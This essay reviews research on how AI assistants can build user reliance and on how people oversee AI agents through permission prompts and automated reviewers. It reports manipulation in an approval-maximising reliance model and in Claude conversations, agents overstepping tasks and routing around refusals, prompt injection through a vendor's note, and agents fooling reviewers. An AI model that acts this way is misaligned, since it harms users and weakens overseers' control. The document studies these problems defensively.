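The second term reflects the assumption that people who rely on an assistant question it less and rate the same answer higher. In each round the assistant can give its most helpful answer, which leaves h at zero, or a flattering or engaging answer that builds reliance. The reliance-building answer is slightly less useful and immediately lowers approval by c, but it raises approval in each later round by k for every unit of reliance it adds.

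Oberman's example uses k = 1, c = 0.1, h = 0.01 and no decay. The discount factor, g, is 0.95, so approval in the next round counts for 95% as much as approval now. If the user starts with no reliance, one reliance-building message in the first round costs 0.1 and raises r to 0.01. Its later benefit in a session of n rounds is:

benefit = 0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ⁻¹)

The benefit is 0.097 in a session of 15 rounds, which is less than the cost. In 16 rounds it is 0.102, which is slightly more. Solving for the break-even point gives:

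n = 1 + ln(1 − c(1 − g)/(khg)) / ln g ≈ 15.6

An assistant that maximises approval therefore never builds reliance in a 15-round session but does in a 16-round one, even though the assistant and its scoring are the same. A safety test that used only conversations shorter than 16 rounds would miss this behaviour.

The change at 16 rounds is small. The assistant gains only 0.002 in approval and sends one reliance-building message. The same formulas show how the incentive grows in longer sessions:

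| Rounds in the session | Reliance-building messages in the best strategy | Reliance at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0% |
| 16 | 1 | 1% |
| 30 | 12 | 11% |
| 50 | 27 | 24% |
| 100 | 54 | 42% |
| No limit | 64 | 47% |

The assistant's best strategy is to build reliance at the start and then stop, because reliance built early benefits the assistant for longer and each further message adds less. An observer who began watching after round 64 of an unlimited session would see only helpful answers, given to a user who follows almost half of them without question.

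The discount factor matters just as much. At 0.9, the later benefit of a message never exceeds 0.09, so building reliance is never worthwhile. At 0.99, the best strategy in an unlimited session is to keep building reliance until it reaches about 90%. Oberman chose all these numbers to illustrate the argument, so 15.6 can't be used to judge how long a conversation with a real assistant may safely last.

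### What a cap and a session limit achieve

One common safeguard is to check before release that no single message can change much. This check is useless in Oberman's model. A message can affect only the choices in which the person follows advice, so its effect can never exceed r, the share of choices made that way. Every message therefore passes a test that allows an effect of size r, even as r keeps rising.

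A cap on reliance works better if something outside the conversation enforces it. For example, an assistant that is allowed to advise on only one decision in five can't control more than 20% of a person's decisions. In Oberman's example, the person gets 1 point for doing a hard task they value and 0 for an easy alternative, and the assistant always recommends the easy one. If the assistant controls a share r of the decisions, the person can be sure of averaging 1 − r points per round, which is at least 0.8 under a 20% cap. But the assistant still has an incentive to build reliance up to the cap.

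The guarantee is weaker when one choice affects later ones. Oberman's general bound on the total loss is cap/(1 − g)², while the most a person could lose is 1/(1 − g). The bound is therefore informative only if the cap is below 1 − g, which is 5% when g is 0.95.

A short enough session limit removes an approval-maximising assistant's incentive to build reliance, because every session ends before a reliance-building message can make up for the approval it initially loses. The limit does not cap reliance, however. If an assistant builds reliance for some other reason and each message has an h of 0.2, reliance reaches 96% by the last round of a 15-round session.

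The calculation also assumes that reliance returns to zero between sessions, but a user's habits can last even when the assistant's memory is deleted. A lasting habit does not restore the incentive to change the user if training counts only the approval within each session, because later sessions add nothing to the score. But if training also counts whether the user returns next month and how satisfied they are then, the calculation has to cover the whole relationship, and the incentive can return.

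Neither safeguard restores what the person has already lost. In Oberman's example, the assistant's advice leads to a bad situation that nobody can leave, which might represent a ruined friendship or an unwise house purchase. In each round, the person follows the advice with a probability equal to the cap. With a cap of 5%, the chance of ending up in the bad situation within 50 rounds is 92%. Lowering the cap or ending the session after that doesn't get the person out. A cap also limits good advice, and an assistant that forgets its user is less useful.

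### What the model leaves out

People in the model either obey a message or do what they would have done anyway. A real driver told to turn left might guess that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Much of the value of advice comes from using it to form one's own plan, and someone who does this may consult an assistant constantly while keeping control. Oberman leaves out this use of advice, so measures of how often people consult an assistant can't be substituted for r.

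Oberman's user also keeps the same wants, losing control while still wanting the hard task. Bob, by contrast, does exactly what he wants, but the system has changed what he wants. An assistant could both reduce its user's control and change what the user wants, and a cap on reliance would not stop someone from adopting the assistant's values through ordinary conversation.

The model's third omission is fading skill, since it compares the user with an unassisted self whose ability never declines. If the driver's sense of direction gets worse with disuse, a session limit might return reliance to zero but leave the driver still unable to find the way. This loss can happen even if the assistant gains nothing from it.

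The results depend on two further assumptions. The first is that the assistant can recommend anything the person could do unaided, including carrying on as before. Otherwise, greater reliance could reduce the assistant's power by forcing changes that lower its own score. The second is that approval rises with reliance, which Oberman assumes but does not measure. The incentive depends entirely on this assumption, because if k = 0, building reliance would only lower approval.

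### Disempowering conversations with Claude

Ratings of real conversations offer some indirect evidence on that assumption. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The paper considers an interaction disempowering if it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less in keeping with their values.

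The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mainly measured the potential for these harms. One Claude model removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, but it also removed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. A more capable Claude model rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on such a short scale.

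Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed delusions or made up information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 cases. Moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use.

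In some conversations, Claude told users that ordinary events proved a conspiracy against them. In others, it called a partner "toxic" and said the user must leave. Claude came closest to a predictive assistant when it wrote complete messages to partners or relatives, which users seemed to send unchanged before coming back for the next one. Some regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". Signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% of conversations, and signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048%. Both figures are probably too low, because few people return to a chatbot to say they regret following it.

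Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users had apparently come to believe something false. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own, probably because many of them had already expressed regret. Users therefore seem to rate a harmful conversation lower only once they have noticed the harm.

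These results are consistent with Oberman's assumption but don't confirm it. The ratings come from different people in different conversations, and someone who wants reassurance and gets it may rate generously anyway. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, so it can't show whether the same user would have preferred a less accommodating reply. To estimate k, researchers would need to follow individual users and see whether they rate equally good answers higher as their reliance grows.

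High ratings also don't automatically become training rewards. Developers often train a preference model to score possible answers, and train the assistant to score well on it. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 answers to each and selected those the preference model scored highest. This selection did not change the share of disempowering answers much, so the preference model did not reproduce the bias in the thumbs-up data, but it did not correct for disempowerment either.

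The study does not compare what users did with what they would have done without Claude, so it does not measure influence. A user who sent a cruel message that Claude had drafted might have written a worse one alone. The share of rated conversations with disempowering potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the cause was new models, more vulnerable users or greater openness about personal problems.

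### Whether serving a person's intent reduces their agency

In most of these conversations, users asked for a verdict on a partner or a message to send, and Claude supplied it. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that serving intent in this way is itself dangerous. An AI system is intent-aligned if people would judge its actions consistent with their intentions and goals. They define agency as the capacity to affect the world, which requires being able both to predict what one's actions will do and to change things.

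Mitelut and colleagues point out that people's intentions come partly from outside them, including from the systems they use, so a system that tries to satisfy intentions can succeed by making them simpler. It recommends an option, the user takes it, and over time the user stops considering alternatives. This can happen without the system lying, seeking power or malfunctioning, and the user still feels in charge. They conclude that designers should make preserving agency a separate goal and penalise its loss directly, even at some economic cost.

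Simple simulations support part of this. Truthful, non-coercive systems recommended actions to simulated people who learned from the results. Small random biases grew, and the systems could drastically change the simulated people's values even when their influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. But the researchers chose the rules by which these people learned, so the simulations show that agency can decline in this way but don't establish that real users' agency will.

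Mitelut and colleagues go further, claiming that intent-aligned systems converge on reducing human agency. Whether they do depends on whose intentions count and when. A system that gains from satisfying its user's later intentions has an incentive to change them, as Bob's did. The incentive is much weaker if the system answers only the current request and gains nothing from the next, although it may still change its user by accident.

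They also suggest that software which predicts a person's choices well enough, perhaps more than 30% of the time, could be said to pre-empt their agency. This seems mistaken, because a coin toss correctly predicts about half of yes-or-no choices, and a forecast that nobody sees or acts on leaves the person free to do what they would have done anyway.

A more basic reply is that people often want to delegate. Someone who lets an assistant handle routine invitations makes fewer decisions, but may have more time for the ones they care about. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone is not disempowering in itself, and that losing the ability to navigate by the stars doesn't matter much to a person with satellite navigation. They judge disempowerment by whether people still see their situation accurately and act on their own values.

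Mitelut and colleagues anticipate the related objection that anyone who asks an AI for something implicitly asks it to preserve their agency too. They answer that agency is too important to leave implicit. That answer doesn't address someone who explicitly asks to give up a decision. If designers penalised every loss of agency, an assistant might refuse to take over the invitations, overriding the person's considered choice to protect their ability to choose.

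The delegation reply is strongest when the user wanted to delegate before the assistant could influence that wish. Suppose two people let an assistant answer all their invitations, and both say they are content. One decided to do this before installing the assistant, because she finds the task tedious. The other used to enjoy choosing which invitations to accept, but stopped after a year of the assistant's drafts made choosing feel pointless. We can't tell the two cases apart by how satisfied each person is today. A record of what each wanted at the start would help. So would a month without the assistant, if the second person found that he enjoyed choosing again.

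It also matters whether the user can go back to making the decision themselves. Oberman describes a benevolent assistant that always recommends what the user would have done anyway. The user loses nothing in practice, but if they follow the assistant in 80% of choices (r = 0.8) and its advice turns bad, four choices in five will go wrong until the habit changes. A user who judges the arrangement by its results has no complaint, but one who thinks freedom means not depending on another's goodwill has already lost something. A delegation that is easy to reverse largely satisfies both views.

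Even when a user freely delegates a decision, it can be unclear what serving their intent would mean. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, a user with health problems who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Refusing would override what she wants now, but complying would go against her earlier request. Training the assistant on her approval would favor complying, even if refusing were better for her.

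## Why people approve what an AI agent proposes

A user asks an AI agent to reconcile a company's supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to the outside auditor. The agent reads a vendor's note that contains hidden instructions, and it copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. Then it asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has already approved the auditor and the email tool, the file name looks ordinary, and nothing in the request shows that the file contains the invoice rows the user didn't want to send.

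The example comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). The user can refuse, so the decision is formally theirs. But the agent has already chosen what to propose and when, and the software determines how the proposal is described.

### From the agent's plan to the user's click

The user sees one proposed action and two buttons, one to allow it and one to refuse, although the agent could have prepared a file of totals or asked which figures to include. Refusing holds up the work and may leave the user to explain what should happen instead, so the request works as a nudge towards approval even if nobody meant it to.

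*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. The two figures measure different kinds of disagreement, since a plan raises questions of taste and design as well as safety. Someone who has accepted a plan also has less reason to object to the steps that carry it out.

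Refusing an action doesn't always stop an agent from pursuing the same goal another way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports an interview with a software practitioner who had turned down several requests from OpenAI's Codex during a debugging session. Codex stopped asking but carried on working, and the practitioner felt that it had found a way around the refusals. An agent that looks for another route may be doing its job well, for example by solving the problem without a confidential file. But "deny" can mean "not this command" or "not this whole approach", and the button doesn't let the user specify which.

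How an action is described also affects whether people approve it. Coding agents often ask to run commands whose effects are not clear from their text. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Hossain and colleagues tested how much a better description helps. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's original instructions. Four groups of 20 each saw a different version of the prompt. The versions differed in how much evidence they showed and how they arranged it.

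| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

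For the invoices, the combined statement was that the agent had built the attachment from raw rows and would now send it to the auditor. The user had to judge whether that was acceptable.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. After adjustment, people approved an estimated 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests with the combined statement than with the full log, but this benefit is uncertain because the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The researchers did not register their analyses in advance, so all these results are exploratory. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which may have kept people more alert than they would be at work, where nearly every request is harmless.

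### Approval fatigue

Better prompts take longer to read. At the median times in the table, 100 decisions a day would take 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the combined statement. Few people will keep that up, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that constantly clicking "approve" leads to approval fatigue.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show inattention, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% if three requests in 100 were bad. Detecting inattention requires seeing how users respond to a request that everyone should refuse.

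In a test that a research vendor ran for Anthropic, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 143 of the 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it followed 50 or more other prompts.

The testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing most of these prompts with an automated check. The fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect who saw the command late, because people who click quickly get through more prompts and may have made up more of that group. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when each tester saw the command. Still, these problems are unlikely to fully explain a refusal rate as low as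 13.6%.

Tiredness isn't the only reason to stop reading. Suppose a user starts with no idea how often an agent's requests are harmful and then sees 200 harmless ones in a row. A standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession, gives the chance that the next one is harmful:

1 / (200 + 2) ≈ 0.5%

If reading a request properly takes 17 seconds longer than glancing at it, the user would spend nearly an extra hour on the next 200 requests to find about one that is harmful. Skimming may be reasonable if the likely damage is small. But the formula assumes that the next request resembles the earlier ones. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note break that assumption, and the approval prompt looks the same as before.

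Records of code review show a similar change over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code that AI agents submitted to public software projects. With the reviews ordered by reviewer experience, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth to 42.4% in the latest. Individual reviewers' approval rates rose less, from an average of 30.5% in their earlier reviews to 36.6% in their later ones. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same months.

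Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments per review, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign of habituation. But reviewers would also comment less if the code had fewer faults. The agents received updates during the study, which may have improved their code, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. It is therefore unclear whether reviewers who approved more also approved more bad code.

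### A simulated day with an agent that oversteps

Most of this evidence comes from programmers, but Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people in the United States with no professional software background. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, in which it sorted their inbox, helped them get to the airport and finished their trip plans. Eleven of the actions were necessary for these tasks. The other seven, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them.

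Yan compared three ways of giving permission:

- **Approving each action:** 34 people allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Model review:** 44 people decided on ten actions, including all seven excess ones, after a language model had let the other eight through.
- **Own rules:** 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

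Everyone saw the same plain descriptions of the actions. The table shows how often people approved an excess action when the assistant asked about it.

| Excess action | Approving each action | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
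| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All requests | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who approved each action therefore let through about 2.8 of the seven excess ones. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

Yan registered the main comparison before collecting the data, and it counts all seven excess actions, whether or not the assistant asked about them. People with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of these actions than people asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points fewer than people with model review, but that difference was no longer reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Necessary actions nearly always went ahead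 under all three designs.

Yan randomly assigned only part of the sample and later recruited the rest solely for the group that wrote rules. Among the 94 people recruited first, the gap between those who wrote rules and those who approved each action was 25 points, so the later recruits don't explain the result.

The explanation for the gap comes from exploratory analyses. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. These rules covered 245 excess actions. "Never" blocked 31, "allow" let 15 through, and "ask" sent 199 back to the user, who approved 133. So 133 of the 148 excess actions that went ahead did so because a user approved them when asked.

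The approval rate is high partly because people firmly opposed to an action, such as an assistant reading private messages, could choose "never" and would not see that request. But this can't account for the whole gap, because 60% of all excess actions went ahead in the group with rules, compared with 40% among people who approved each action.

Yan's study can't show why people with rules approved more. They may have felt that they had already dealt with the risk by choosing "ask". Requests also meant different things to the two groups, since people with model review knew that the assistant asked when it was unsure, while people with rules knew only that their own rule required it to ask.

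"Ask" was a sensible choice for spending, because "never" would have blocked the airport ride and "allow" would have let the agent buy the lounge pass. It was harder to justify for private information. Both actions in that category went beyond the task, so "never" would have blocked nothing the task needed, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask". They did not know in advance which actions the rule would cover.

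Yan labelled actions as excess if the task didn't need them, but people may still have wanted some of them. Many travellers, for example, would be glad of a call to confirm their flight. Excluding the airport call, people asked to approve each action let through 32% of the excess actions. Before the simulated day, participants had also said what they would want in similar cases. Someone who had answered "never" was later asked to approve the matching action under an "ask" rule 56 times, and approved it 24 times. This exploratory result comes closer to measuring influence, though some people may have changed their minds for good reasons once they saw the details.

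Measuring this directly would require a group whose assistant never suggested insurance or a lounge pass, to see how many people asked for them anyway. The choices also had no real consequences, and people might be more protective of their own bank records. Participants reported a strong sense of control under all three designs, so their ratings did not show that one design protected them less.

### What people do with real agents

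Public reports of damage show where approval fails, though not how often. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 reports of coding agents misusing files: 158 cases of confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses with no known damage. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80, the user had allowed actions to run without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information. Some reports fall into both groups.

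Faults in the AI model contributed to 168 reports and faults in the software around it to 218, so careless approval is only one of several causes. People also have little reason to report a request they read and refused. Even so, the reports show that an approval can remain in effect after it has served its purpose. One user turned off delete protection so an agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

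Salerno and colleagues asked practitioners how they handle permission requests, in 18 interviews and a survey. Of the 107 people who answered the survey's permission questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another said that clicking every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

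About 77% of the same people said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so for unexpected requests. If that is accurate, much of their skimming does little harm. But most of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command, so people may overestimate how well they pick out the requests that matter.

Developers who carefully review the code an agent writes may still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. An action can leak a password or delete a file without leaving a trace in the code. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than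 those who didn't, perhaps because heavy users hear about more incidents.

Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Salerno and colleagues warn against reading repeated approval as a preference, because it may reflect fatigue or a deadline.

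### Whether oversight weakens the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer," which is a stronger claim than that people get tired. An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can study them. The user, who also wants the task finished, falls back on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Each shortcut leaves the user with less practice at analysis and less knowledge of what the agent is doing, which makes the next decision harder. The argument extends Bainbridge's work on automated plants to AI agents, including the worry about people who never learned to do the job by hand.

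They also describe how poor approvals could affect the agent. A click on "allow" authorises an action, but a developer may also use it in training as a sign that the agent did well. In the earlier invented case, the less independent overseer approved 97 of 100 actions instead of 92, and all five extra actions were unwanted. If a smooth summary also leads an overseer to approve more unwanted actions, training that rewards approval will favour smooth summaries over full descriptions.

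The summary then makes the overseer's next decisions less careful, and those decisions become the next round of training data. This loop can arise without anyone intending it if a score counts approvals without checking whether they were right. Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility and do not measure it in a deployed agent. Whether it occurs depends on how developers use approvals, and independent checks on the approved actions would weaken it.

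The evidence for lasting harm to overseers is weaker than the evidence for fatigue. Anthropic's testers did worse within a session, but a night's sleep might reverse that decline. Yu and colleagues' reviewers changed over months, but they may have been responding to better code. Neither study tested whether people had become less able to spot a bad action when they tried.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the view that people will adapt by arguing that agents may be changing too fast for users to catch up. They partly agree with the view that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but reply that people rarely study explanations closely and that a wrong explanation can mislead. Hossain and colleagues found that fuller prompts more than halved unsafe approvals but still left many, which supports both sides. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 42% of respondents said they sometimes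 skip an agent's reasoning because of limited time, fatigue or too much information.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the view that well-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary. They argue that this view relies on future progress, and that training on people's preferences can't solve the problem if tired people supply the preferences. Their argument is convincing for agents trained mainly on approval, but less so for methods that use other evidence of whether an action was right.

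Experienced users may also be shifting from approving each step to intervening when something looks wrong, rather than giving up oversight. The Decoder, reporting on a study Anthropic published in February 2026, says new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions. According to jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki with notes on the same study, that share rises to more than 40% among people with at least 750 sessions, while interruptions rise from 5% of turns to about 9%.

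Some of the rise in interruptions would happen anyway, because a user who no longer gets prompts has to interrupt to stop an action. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. An interruption also has to come in time. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting emails from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

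Users keep objecting to what agents produce. In the real coding sessions analysed in *SWE-chat* (2026), they interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and pushed back after about 46% of prompts, even when they left all the coding to the agent. But those fully delegated sessions introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines of code, compared with 0.15 when people and agents wrote code together. Users objected about equally often in both, so how often someone objects is a poor guide to whether they are catching the dangerous mistakes.

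### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems classed as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the system's output, watch for anomalies, and override or stop the system. The design must also enable them to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system, which the article calls automation bias.

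Awareness of the risks may not help much by itself. Warnings did not reduce the effect of biased autocomplete on people's opinions, and the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who knew of security incidents were not more careful. Mitchell and colleagues object that rules on human oversight list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can do it over many decisions.

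Article 14 does not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An assistant that books airport rides is unlikely to count as high-risk, so Article 14 would probably not cover people in the position of Yan's participants even then.

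## Predicting the overseer's decisions and keeping them independent

An overseer who approves 97 of every 100 requests is easy to predict. Software could therefore act on a forecast of the overseer's answer and only occasionally ask the overseer. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed this in *Human in counterfactual loop*, an essay on the website Arbital.

Each time Christiano's system needs a decision, it flips a weighted coin. It explains the situation to a person and records the answer only if the coin comes up heads, perhaps once in 100,000 flips. Whatever the result, the system acts on a prediction of what the person would say if asked. A million actions would take about ten human decisions. The coin has to be unpredictable so that those ten are representative of the rest.

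An overseer who makes so few decisions can spend hours on each, or share it with a group. The decision can arrive long after the system has acted, because its purpose is to test and improve the forecasts. The system therefore tries to predict what the overseer would decide after careful thought, which may differ from what they would click during another task.

Christiano would keep some consultations, because the predictor needs examples and a person who is rarely consulted may forget how to do the job. He thinks this forgetting is easy to prevent, since one person could review a few decisions a day on behalf of thousands of machines.

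With a good predictor, every failure would come either from a wrong forecast or from a mistake the person would have made too, and the person's mistakes may be common. Another of Christiano's essays, *Act based agents*, concedes that such systems have only as much foresight as their users. It suggests that users could take days to assess what an AI decides in seconds, and get help from other AI systems. But if the AI being assessed also provides the help, the user's judgement is no longer independent of it.

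### Forecasts and automatic reviewers in use

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts whether a user would let an agent share a piece of personal data. The researchers asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. For each request, participants could answer yes or no, and either make the answer permanent or have the assistant ask again next time. The researchers then gave a language model each user's earlier answers, some personal details, and predictions based on similar users.

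The model predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. People had allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests, so a program that always said yes would have scored 69%. Without any of a user's earlier answers, the model scored 66.9%, slightly worse than always saying yes. With answers from one to four earlier tasks, it scored 77.7%. It granted 15.2% of the requests that users had refused. Limiting it to answers it was confident in raised its accuracy to 94.4% but left about three-quarters of the requests to the user.

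These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy, because Wu and colleagues tested it only on permanent answers. They left out cases in which people wanted the assistant to ask again, which are likely harder to predict. Accuracy also varied widely between users. The model made no mistakes for 12.7% of them, but was right only 49% of the time for one person who shared freely in some areas of life and refused in others.

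Some of the answers the model learned from were also poor. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed certain data, they shared the data about 78% of the time, and a model that predicted their decisions perfectly would repeat those mistakes.

Companies that make coding agents have already replaced many user approvals with automatic reviewers. These judge whether an action is safe and fits the user's request, rather than predicting whether a particular user would approve it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes OpenAI's version, in which a second agent decides whether Codex may act outside its sandbox. In its example of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, Codex took 9,280 inside the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals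 and asked the user about the other three, whereas under manual approval it would have asked 720 times.

Claude Code's auto mode works similarly. It became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. It returns to manual approval after three refusals in a row or 20 in one session.

| Automatic reviewer | What it had to catch | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Codex Auto-review | Invented cases of an agent overstepping its task | 90.3% |
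| Codex Auto-review | Invented cases of hidden instructions hijacking the agent | 99.3% |
| Claude Code auto mode | The dangerous commands shown to Anthropic's paid testers | 89.0% |
| Claude Code auto mode, after improvements | Attacks written by the safety company Apollo Research | 93% |

The tests differ too much to rank the two products, but the third row compares auto mode directly with people. Auto mode blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% with auto mode alone to 89.6%.

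Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety software had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences between the users or their tasks may explain part of the gap.

Automatic reviewers do worse when it is unclear how much the user has authorised. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested auto mode on such tasks and found that it missed considerably more than the 17% Anthropic had reported, partly because it did not check file edits. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers sometimes misled OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands. An agent hiding its intentions could also write a harmless-looking request, or do its damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check.

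Better evidence helps automatic reviewers as well as people. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes an automatic reviewer that receives a report of what a command would do. In one test, the user asked an agent to run a deployment tool, and the report showed that the tool would also overwrite the project's source code. The reviewer blocked the command. The median review took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without a report.

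Clear rules help too. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026), adding examples to the rules raised the share of violations one model caught from 89.3% to 98.2% and cut the share of harmless actions it interrupted from 30.6% to 4.8%. Beno works for a company in this business, and the test used invented actions.

### When a model copies a hurried overseer

Developers could instead train a reviewer to copy users' own approvals. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 50 of them harmful. A careful overseer refuses 45 of the harmful ones, while a hurried overseer refuses only 30 of those 45. Both approve every harmless request. A model then learns to copy the hurried overseer perfectly.

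| Who decides | Requests refused | Harmful requests let through | Agreement with the careful overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful overseer | 45 | 5 | 100% |
| Hurried overseer | 30 | 20 | 98.5% |
| Model that copies the hurried overseer | 30 | 20 | 98.5% |
| Program that approves everything | 0 | 50 | 95.5% |

The model and the careful overseer disagree on only 15 requests:

agreement = (1,000 − 15) / 1,000 = 98.5%

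Yet the model lets through four times as many harmful actions. The agreement rate doesn't show this because 950 of the requests are harmless and everyone approves them. If the developers tested the model against the hurried overseer's own decisions, it would score 100%.

OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of actions that users had approved. It therefore rarely blocks actions that users would approve, but the result doesn't show whether the users were right to approve them.

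Even agreement with a careful overseer can be hard to interpret. A model that agrees with the overseer on 99% of 1,000 requests disagrees on ten. If it wrongly approves all ten, it lets through 15 harmful actions instead of the overseer's five. If it wrongly refuses all ten, it still lets through five and causes ten needless interruptions. Developers therefore need to report the two kinds of error separately.

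An overseer's haste can also lead an agent to ask for approval less often. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that learns from a developer's approvals. When a simulated developer approved 95% of requests, the agent inferred a preference for fewer check-ins and relaxed its checks on low-risk plans, but kept them on security-sensitive files. A real developer who approved 95% of requests without reading them could have the same effect.

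### Which decisions to sample

A model that stands in for an overseer should learn from decisions the overseer made carefully and before seeing any forecast. Asking the overseer less often leaves more time for each decision. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw only a short description typically took 16 seconds to decide. At that speed, 1,000 requests take about four and a half hours. With only 100 requests, the overseer could spend more than two and a half minutes on each in the same total time.

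An overseer who reviewed only the cases that the model refuses or finds difficult would miss its worst mistakes. In the example, all 30 of the model's refusals are correct, and the 15 harmful requests that a careful overseer would have caught are among its 970 approvals. OpenAI's illustration has the same problem, because the user sees three difficult cases and none of the 713 that the reviewer approved.

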